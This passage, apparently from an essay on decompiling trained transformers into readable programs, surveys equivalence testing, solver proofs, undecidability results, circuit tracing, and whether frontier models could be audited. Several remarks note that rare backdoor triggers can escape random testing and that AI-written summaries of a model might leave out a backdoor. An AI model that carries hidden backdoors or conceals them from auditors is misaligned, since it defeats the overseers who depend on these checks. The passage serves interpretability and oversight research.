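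Machine code also consists of separate instructions with documented meanings. A classical decompiler can translate them one by one and then remove only what cannot affect the result. In a trained network, the meaning of a single weight depends on thousands of others. Huang and colleagues' pruning removes parts that affect the result a little, so the step that makes the program readable also reduces its accuracy.

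Transformer decompilation may still be able to borrow the order of work used for software, in which a mechanical translation comes first and a language model then cleans it up. In Kohli and colleagues' tests, systems that started from a classical decompiler's output passed 25 to 58% of the time, while systems that read assembly directly passed 3 to 7%. The models and training also differed, but the gap suggests giving a language model an exact D-RASP translation to simplify and name, instead of raw weights. The exact translation could then serve as the reference for checking the result, as the classical decompiler's output does for Faultless.

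Recompiling can check decompiled software but not a decompiled transformer. The same compiler with the same settings normally turns the same source into the same machine code, so getting the original bytes back is strong evidence that a decompiled program is right. Training takes examples as input, not a program, and starts from random weights, so nobody can run it on a decompiled program and expect the original weights back. Knowing how training works can still help with decompiling, as it did when Goedecke mapped the games from the sizes of first-layer weights.

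Small errors can matter less in a network than in ordinary software. One wrong comparison in a binary can open a security hole, but most users would not care if a language model gave a word a probability of 0.70 and the decompiled program gave it 0.71. Exact equality may therefore be too strict a standard, and checking a program against a network needs its own methods. The warning about tests still applies, especially for rare inputs.

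A transformer is harder to read one part at a time than ordinary software is. A function has a boundary, and its arguments and calls show most of what goes in and out. Attention heads and MLPs have boundaries too, but they all read from and write to the same residual stream.

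## Checking that a program and a network compute the same function

Recompiling can't check a decompiled network, so researchers have to test the program in other ways. The program should match the network, including the network's mistakes, but many published checks instead compare it with a specification, which states the right answer for each input. Michaud and colleagues' proof for binary addition did this.

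Either comparison can use any of four methods, from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What a clean result guarantees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | A low error rate on inputs drawn the same way, at a stated confidence | Misses rare inputs |
| Search for counterexamples | Nothing, though a good search finds errors that random tests miss | May look in the wrong place |
| Running every input | Agreement on the whole domain | The domain must be small |
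| Proof with a constraint solver | Agreement on the whole domain, which can include real numbers | Time, and errors in translating the problem for the solver |

### How many random tests are enough

If a program and a network disagree on a fraction e of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all agree is (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1%, this drops to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

If a program and a network agree on 299 independent tests, their disagreement rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below some other small value e takes about 3/e tests, which is 3,000 for 0.1% and three million for one in a million. In the Breakout test, the programs matched the network in all 49,189 states. If those states were independent draws, the true disagreement rate is probably below one in 16,000.

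The calculation assumes that the test inputs come from the distribution that matters and that nobody used them to build or choose the program. It also doesn't show which inputs make up the remaining 1%. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one in a billion inputs, a tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

A search is meant to find disagreements faster by testing inputs where they are likely. Weiss and colleagues' search found false email addresses that random sampling had missed. But an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the program and the network agree. SobolBox, a tool that looks for errors near the extremes of a network's outputs, reports that a property holds when it finds no violation there. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

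### The audit of Transformer Programs

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues audited Transformer Programs by training 2,160 of them on nine tasks and comparing their answers with the specifications. Earlier studies had reported the share of output tokens that were correct. The audit also counted whole answers, and it looked for failures in the best program for each task. Four of these were:

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct | A failing input | Program's answer | Right answer |
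|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 6 at every position | 7 at every position |
| Sort | 100% | 100% | 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 |
| Reverse the input | 99.96% | 99.79% | 3 1 3 | 3 3 3 | 3 1 3 |
| Tokens by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 1 3 4 3 4 4 4 | 4 4 1 | 4 3 1 |

The gap between token accuracy and whole-answer accuracy was widest for addition, where the best program got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of sums. One wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, and the usual token score for addition also includes filler positions that are not part of the answer.

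The histogram program is the one that lacked seven as a possible output. To see how common such failures were, the researchers ran another model of the same size on all 335,922 strings of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42: all six strings in which one symbol appears seven times, and 36 of the 216 in which one symbol appears six times. Six was among its possible outputs, so a missing label doesn't explain every failure. A tester choosing strings uniformly at random from this set would need about 24,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 42.

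The researchers then retrained the model from five random starts, with 45% of the examples built to contain high counts. All five models were correct on all 335,922 strings. The same remedy made sorting worse. Five ordinary sorting models had failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs, and the extra examples raised the average to 48. Every model sorted six identical numbers correctly after the change, but the models failed on more of the other inputs. Both averages are below 0.3%, so a few hundred random tests could easily have missed the difference. After about 30 retraining runs with various mixtures of examples, one sorting model was correct on every input.

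The first histogram program outputs six when given seven 4s, but the Python is still a faithful decompilation because the network behind it makes the same mistake. A program that output seven would count correctly but would match the network less closely.

The audit includes one clear mismatch between a program and its network, in the addition model that was still blending its options. The network scored about 76 percentage points higher than the code extracted from it, so the two disagreed on at least roughly three-quarters of sums. A check therefore has to compare the code with the version of the network that people will use.

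### Proof with a constraint solver

A constraint solver can check a whole range of inputs at once. The researcher writes the network and the program as equations with the same input, then adds the condition that their outputs differ. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the network and the program agree on every input in that range.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain how this works for ReLU networks. Their small example always returns its input, by computing

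y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

A decompiler might reduce this network to `return x`. To prove that correct, one can split the problem by whether each ReLU is on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero):

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x ≥ 0 | x |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 | x |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Within each case the network is linear, so a standard method can solve that case, and y equals x in all four. But n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 10⁹⁰ cases. Their solver splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to, and many ReLUs never need splitting. They used it to prove, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

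An annual competition now compares tools of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists an image classifier with 138 million weights among the benchmarks. But a typical question about an image classifier is local, such as whether slight changes to one picture can alter its label, while decompilation requires an answer for all inputs. The networks in the main benchmark for vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. A file format introduced in 2026 lets users state properties of several networks together, which should make it easier to compare a network with a program compiled into weights.

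Rounding is another difficulty because many solvers use exact real numbers, while a network rounds after each step. A counterexample very close to a boundary may therefore hold in one kind of arithmetic and fail in the other. The competition's organizers don't penalize a counterexample whose output misses the required value by up to 0.0001, but they don't let it overturn another tool's proof either. Comparing a program with a network raises the same problem when two outputs nearly tie.

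Lee and colleagues used a solver called Z3 to look for errors in Transformer Programs. They accepted a counterexample only after running the Python code on it and seeing the wrong answer. One run can't confirm that no counterexample exists, so that verdict depends on an accurate translation of the program into constraints. For the double histogram, the solver needed about 100 minutes to cover the 46,656 strings of six values, and it did not finish the 279,936 strings of seven values in eight hours. They ran the program on all of those strings instead and found no errors. On domains this small, running every input is simpler and faster than using the solver.

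Solvers work better on short programs than on network weights. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP, the RASP dialect that counts earlier tokens. The verifier turns every count into a running total that changes by at most one at each token. An existing model checker then tries to prove that two programs accept the same strings at every length, or returns a string on which they differ. They used the verifier to search for shorter versions of 18 programs, and it confirmed an equivalent program for 15 of them within five minutes each. Checking the candidates for "more a's than b's" took 20 seconds in total. The failures included the programs for brackets nested up to three deep and up to twelve deep.

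A verifier for C-RASP could prove that a decompiled program meets a specification for inputs of every length, which testing cannot do. It would not show whether the program matches the network, because known translations from transformers into C-RASP start from idealized transformers.

### What no checker can decide

Better solvers will not remove all of these limits. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on some networks.

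Equivalence is even harder to check for recurrent networks, which read inputs of any length. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) compared recurrent language models with one hidden layer of ReLUs to automata that give each string a weight. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such pair, whether the two give all strings the same weights. Their proof uses the ability of a recurrent network with unlimited precision to simulate any computer program. The network can store a string of bits in one number by using them as digits in base 4, so that 101 becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64. A general equivalence checker could then decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

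For language models whose probabilities sum to one, however, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to any single string. It lists strings until they account for nearly all the probability, at which point the two probabilities of any remaining string can't differ by much.

For transformers, theorists usually study a simpler question: whether any input makes the network give a certain output, such as "accept". Checking equivalence is at least as hard, because a program that always rejects matches the network only if no input makes the network accept. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved the simpler question undecidable for a kind of transformer common in theoretical work.

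In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed that no algorithm can always determine whether a transformer accepts any string, even if the transformer has only two attention layers and no information about positions. Such a transformer can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it can accept a string only if a² − 2b² = 1, where a and b are the numbers of a's and b's. Three a's and two b's satisfy this, since 9 − 8 = 1. The transformer accepts at least one string exactly when its equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every polynomial equation.

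Real networks have a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits for each value, and either limit makes equivalence decidable. A length limit leaves finitely many inputs to try. Fixed precision leaves a recurrent network with finitely many hidden states, which makes it a finite automaton. But there are far too many inputs or states to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. Eight 16-bit hidden values have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸.

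Methods cleverer than exhaustive search also have limits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that with a bound on length, the problem is NP-complete if the bound is small compared with the network, and much harder if it can be exponentially large. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that certifying that a given output never occurs is co-NP-complete even for a transformer with bounded inputs, finite arithmetic, two layers of one head each and no MLPs. Wurm found the same difficulty for checking extracted rules.

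Even at fixed precision, a transformer with no limit on input length can behave in ways that no test would reveal. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) built counters from transformers whose heads each attend to exactly one position. As a number n grows, the size of the network grows only polynomially, but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 6, that is more than 10¹⁹ tokens. A program that rejects every string would be wrong, but it would agree with this network on every input anyone could try. Deciding whether two transformers of this kind are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory needed can grow exponentially with their size.

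All these results concern the worst case. A network trained to copy strings probably contains no giant counter, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot contain one.

### Checking the steps

A program and a network can produce the same outputs through different steps. One of the retrained histogram models, for example, gets the right answer in an odd way. Given seven 4s, it correctly counts seven, but that count pushes its answer towards six. It outputs seven only because it also adds up the counts at all seven positions and uses the total, 49.

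Intervention tests, which change a program's variable and the matching part of the network together, can expose differences in method. The toy letter-counting transformer and `count_letters` make a small example. Both answer "b" for "bba" and for "aaabbbb". The program's count of a's seems to correspond to the first coordinate of the network's residual stream after the attention head. The test is to run both on "bba" but replace that one quantity with its value from "aaabbbb":

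| | Value for a | Value for b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count_letters`, on "bba" | 1 | 2 | b |
| Network, on "bba" | 3 | 4 | b |
| `count_letters`, after the swap | 3 | 2 | a |
| Network, after the swap | 2.57 | 4 | b |

The outputs differ because the program stores counts, while the network stores frequencies multiplied by 6, plus its bonus for the last letter. Three a's outnumber the two b's in "bba", but three letters out of seven is a lower frequency than two out of three. The swap revealed this difference, which neither original input had shown. The program would pass this test if it used frequencies instead.

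A program must pass this test to describe the network's steps, but passing is not sufficient, as Méloux and colleagues showed with an XOR network. The result also depends on which variables the researcher chooses to match.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks use the same program without proposing what that program is. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or those of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation between them. The score is 1 if the two outcomes are about equally common, as expected when the networks run the same program, and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

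The paper applied this method to language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this task and the Pythia models share another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although some of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2.

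One possible new check for a decompiler is to compile its program back into weights with Tracr and compare the result with the original network. A high similarity score would support the program without anyone having to match variables by hand. However, the comparison would be fair only if the compiled weights were similar enough to trained ones, and researchers would need to know which parts of each network matter to the task.

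### Compact proofs

Knowing how a network works can also make it easier to prove things about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives n − 1, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates.

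The researchers used this explanation to write proofs that each model reaches at least a certain accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. The table gives averages:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the split into attention and copying | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof treats attention, copying and the direct path from the last token to the output separately. It directly checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), then uses a mathematical argument to extend the result to the remaining inputs. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

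These proofs compare a network with a specification, but the method also works with other scores. A researcher could treat a decompiled program's output as the right answer, and the proof would then give a lower bound on how often the network matches the program. For this task, the specification and the natural decompiled program are both `max(numbers)`, so the second proof guarantees that the program matches an average model on at least 95.3% of inputs. The proof doesn't rely on sampling, so the bound needs no confidence level.

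The proofs also test the explanations they are based on. A proof must use worst-case values for whatever its explanation leaves out, so an explanation that misses something important gives a weak guarantee of accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations tended to give tighter guarantees. A program such as `sort_letters`, which gives the right answers by the wrong steps, would not help shorten a proof.

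A good explanation can still give a weak guarantee. Suppose a network's output includes 100 small unexplained terms, each +0.1 or −0.1 at random. Their sum will usually be between −2 and 2, but a proof that can't use their signs has to allow for a sum of −10. Gross and colleagues call the accumulation of such errors a key challenge for compact proofs. Some of their shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, for models that are right more than 99.9% of the time. A deeper network would have more of these terms, and the errors from one layer would pass through the next.

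## Whether a program decompiled from a frontier model could be read

Nobody has decompiled a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable language models of its time. Whether a person could read the resulting program depends on its length, whether its parts can be understood separately, and who the reader is.

### A terabyte of weights

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the program would be far too long. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph that a person can keep in mind. They add that if this were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages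 ago.

Some networks certainly have no short program. Suppose a network has memorized a million random ten-digit phone numbers. Each number takes about 33 bits, so any program that gives the same answers must hold at least 33 million bits, or about four megabytes. But the program is easy to understand:

```python
def phone(name):
    return directory[name]
```

A directory is data, and nobody needs to read it from start to finish. Much of what a language model has learned may be data of this kind. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a program could look up the state in one table and its capital in another, and the same line of code would work for every city. Readability would then depend on the length of the code rather than the amount of data. It is not known how much of a frontier model would become code and how much would become data.

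A paragraph is also a stricter limit than programmers accept. They maintain programs of half a million lines by reading the parts they need.

Separating code from data helps less with knowledge that isn't a list of facts. For example, "sick" can be praise or a complaint depending on the words around it, and the rules for telling which have many exceptions. A program could keep the exceptions in a table, but a reader couldn't predict the program's answers without studying the entries. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that shortening a description removes the unusual cases first, and those are often where the safety risks are.

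### Networks written to be readable

One way to estimate how much code a task needs is to have an AI agent write the shortest readable network it can. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, did this for 17 tasks. The agent wrote the weights of a small transformer in code, saw its score on 200 examples, and revised it over 30 to 50 rounds. The rules forbade training and favoured structure that a person could understand. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5:

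| | 13 algorithmic tasks | 4 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Multiplication, sorting, edit distance | Type of question, sentiment of a sentence |
| Accuracy on new examples | 100% in all 26 runs | 87% on type of question; worse than always giving the most common answer on paraphrases |
| Size | Median of 166 parameters for the smallest accurate network | About 190,000 parameters |

For the algorithmic tasks, the agent mostly translated textbook methods into weights. One of its networks finds the greatest common divisor of two three-digit numbers by repeating a block of three ReLU units 1,000 times. As a program, it is:

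```python
def gcd(a, b):
    for _ in range(1000):
        a, b = abs(a - b), min(a, b)
    return a
```

For 84 and 36, the pair becomes (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and finally (12, 0), where it stays. A thousand passes are just enough for 999 and 1, the slowest three-digit case. A reader can see from the code why the program would return 8,999 for 9,999 and 1.

The size of these networks also depended on which model wrote them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 solved nearly all the same tasks, but the median size of their smallest accurate networks was 41,600 parameters for Sonnet and 100,000 for Haiku. A long program may therefore only mean that the decompiler was not good enough to find a short one.

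The best network for judging sentiment separates code from data. The data are 1,515 hand-written word patterns. The code has three stages: it finds any patterns that occur, reverses positive ones that follow a word such as "not", and adds up the evidence. Mehta and colleagues call these language models crude, and the models' accuracy stopped improving after about three-quarters of the rounds.

The agents also had trouble with tasks that seem to need many layers of processing. In another experiment, they wrote an 865-line program that turns photographs into features for predicting brain activity. It predicted activity in the first visual areas of the brain as well as AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, did. In later areas, its predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.317, compared with 0.391 for AlexNet. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the agents combine only one or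 two stages of familiar operations and cannot yet program a deep hierarchy without training.

This evidence supports the length argument for language only indirectly, because the agents had to invent their methods, while a decompiler could extract methods from a trained network.

### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

Mehta and colleagues also tested readability without counting lines. Opus 5.5 described each of its best networks in at most 200 words. A fresh session of the same model then tried to rebuild the network from only the description and the task. As a control, other sessions built a network for the task without a description.

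For the algorithmic tasks, the descriptions evidently conveyed the original networks' compact design. On average, the rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while the controls had 2,043 times as many. Accuracy doesn't show that the descriptions helped, because every rebuilt network and every control was 100% accurate.

On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Their errors correlated with the original's at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.51 for the controls. A 200-word description can't list 1,515 word patterns, so a session had to supply its own, which may explain some of the difference from the original. For classifying questions, some controls wrote rule lists with 207 million parameters, and these could score higher than the original, so a longer and less readable program can be more accurate on language tasks.

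The test measures whether one session of Opus 5.5 can understand another. Both sessions have the same background knowledge, which a human reader may lack. For example, the description of the multiplication network is written for a reader who knows what an attention sink is, and it uses the term "tropical decoder" for the final step. A person who followed such a description would understand the network, but the test doesn't measure how many people could follow one.

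### Language models trained to have readable parts

If the whole program is too long, a person might still read it one part at a time, provided the parts have few connections to one another. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and kept the models' connections very few by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

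They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The one that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

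Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It amounts to this:

```python
def close_list(tokens):
    depth = tokens.count("[") / len(tokens)
    return "]]" if depth > threshold else "]"
```

The program's depth value wrongly shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Two opening brackets give a depth of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so reading one small part of the program revealed a weakness in models that nobody had analyzed.

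A sparse model this readable needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues conclude that their method cannot fully interpret frontier models or produce readable ones. They picked three circuits that looked simple to interpret by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, a million circuits would take one researcher about 4,000 working years.

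The circuits are also less separate than functions in ordinary software. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, not counting another 1,217 from parts the explanation leaves out.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined weight-sparse transformers one weight at a time, without choosing a task first. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to pick out those places. One function returns true when the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one is made of letters.

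Each function was tested by restoring the weight only where the function was true. A function passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and if the function was false at least half the time. The last condition rules out answers like "always". The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a function that passed.

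| Model | On the text used to write the function | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The second column is needed to avoid concluding that 12% of Pythia's weights were readable. Even the successful functions describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, so they are more like comments on a program than the program itself.

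### Tracing circuits in ordinary language models

Frontier models aren't sparse, so other researchers build a readable stand-in for part of an existing model. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a component whose features are easier to interpret. Each graph the method draws shows how these features affect each other and the output for a single prompt. Extra terms with no interpretation make up the difference between the stand-in and the real MLPs.

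One measure of success is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through interpretable features. This share rose from 37% with an earlier design to 61% with a later one, so about two-fifths of the influence still passed through at least one unexplained term.

The early graphs also left out how attention heads select which tokens to attend to. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, added this step but listed many open questions. The research group OpenMOSS has since built replacements for attention and MLPs, and the website Neuronpedia offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

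A stand-in may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits of a model's own MLP neurons work as well as equally small circuits of learned features. *ADAG* (2026) automates tracing a circuit, grouping its neurons and describing each group in plain language. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that short descriptions can predict when neurons in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, activate strongly. A program would also need to predict weak activations, because many small effects can add up to a different answer.

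Each graph covers only one of the prompts that a program would have to handle. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) tested how much the graphs vary when models complete sentences like the one about John and Mary going to the store. In three language models, the circuits changed with the structure of the prompt but fell into a small number of families. A program for this one task would therefore need several branches and a rule for choosing between them.

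Some parts look like ordinary code. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes what happens when a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is really red. The model stores both colours in a general-purpose slot without labelling whose view each one is. A separate signal selects Anna's belief or reality when the model answers a question. Flipping that signal switched the answer without changing the stored colours in several model families. The essay concludes that learned networks contain variables and pointers, though it describes only fragments of the program.

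### AI systems as readers

AI systems can already work through programs longer than any person would read in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for mistakes.

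Sumner read many but not all of the million or so new lines, comparing them with the original. Sumner also checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies, and relied on a test suite with more than a million checks. The new version had 19 known regressions, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` skips it in release builds. One such line updated a file list, so release builds silently stopped updating it.

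Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to this reliance on tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be enough for a million lines of "unreviewed" new code. Whether the code was unreviewed depends on whether AI review counts, and the same question would arise for a decompiled model.

Bun was an easier case in one important respect, because the team already understood the original Zig version, whereas nobody understands a frontier model. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust version.

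Suppose AI systems read a ten-million-line program decompiled from a frontier model and give an auditor a ten-page summary. The auditor then knows what the systems reported. To show understanding, the auditor should also be able to predict what the model will do in new situations, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. One could test this much as Mehta and colleagues tested their descriptions, by giving the summary to people who have never seen the program and comparing their predictions with the model's behaviour.

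Such a test would expose a vague summary but could miss one that left out a backdoor. Adding more AI readers would help only if they didn't all overlook the same things, as copies of one model might.

The program would still be useful to an auditor who never reads most of it, because the auditor could ask which lines support a claim in the summary and run them. A readable program can also show where to look. When Mehta and colleagues' agents wrote a model to predict brain activity from stories, its score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 in one step. The jump led the researchers to read the features added at that step, which recorded only a word's position in the story, not its meaning. These features raised the score by fitting a distortion at the start and end of each brain scan.

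### Proof without reading

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a way to trust a program that nobody has read. AI systems would extract what a network has learned, write it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification that people control. The code would then run in place of the network.

They argue that neural networks are better than ordinary programs at learning, but not at running what they have learned. Training can improve weights in small steps, but a search through all possible Python programs can't progress that way. They see no reason why ordinary code should perform worse once training has found a good method.

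Proofs suit this plan because they are hard to find but easy to check, even if an untrustworthy system wrote them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, which could be far shorter than the program.

The code replaces the network and doesn't have to match it, so there is no need to prove the two equivalent. But the code must be as capable as the network, and the networks that Mehta and colleagues' agents wrote for language tasks fall well short of that. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that an AI system might need human-level general intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late for safety. As an alternative, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having a second AI system read the first one's weights.

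Another difficulty is writing the specification. A rule that nobody can enter a computer without a valid password is fairly easy to state formally, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems like this, but harmful advice is much harder to define. Writing the proofs may now be easier than writing the specification, since Papazov and colleagues have already used GPT-6 Astra to prove small extracted controllers correct.

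### Whole models and sub-programs

Hendrycks and Hiscott would put less effort into studying mechanisms. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers took months to find the parts responsible for one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

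Automated tracing has weakened the objection about labour that Hendrycks and Hiscott made in May 2025. Their objection about changed formats still stands, as the varying circuits for the John and Mary task show. Their comparison of models with complex natural systems doesn't settle whether a model's mechanisms can be understood, since biologists study the mechanisms of such systems. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who work on interpretability, also think that understanding a model is more like biology than engineering.

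Huang and colleagues take a middle position. They doubt that a whole language model has a simple program, but expect it to contain short sub-programs. The evidence so far fits this view best. Researchers have found short methods for copying text, closing quotation marks and keeping track of a character's beliefs, but nothing close to a program for a whole language model. Gao and colleagues are less sure that researchers will find such methods for harder behaviour, and warn that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

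An auditor might need only part of the program. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to mirror a frontier model on a narrow set of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusal. In a first experiment with small models, they learned maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. They then changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string and used the maps to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A sub-program for deception would be far more useful, but the auditor would also need evidence that no other part of the model can produce the same behaviour.
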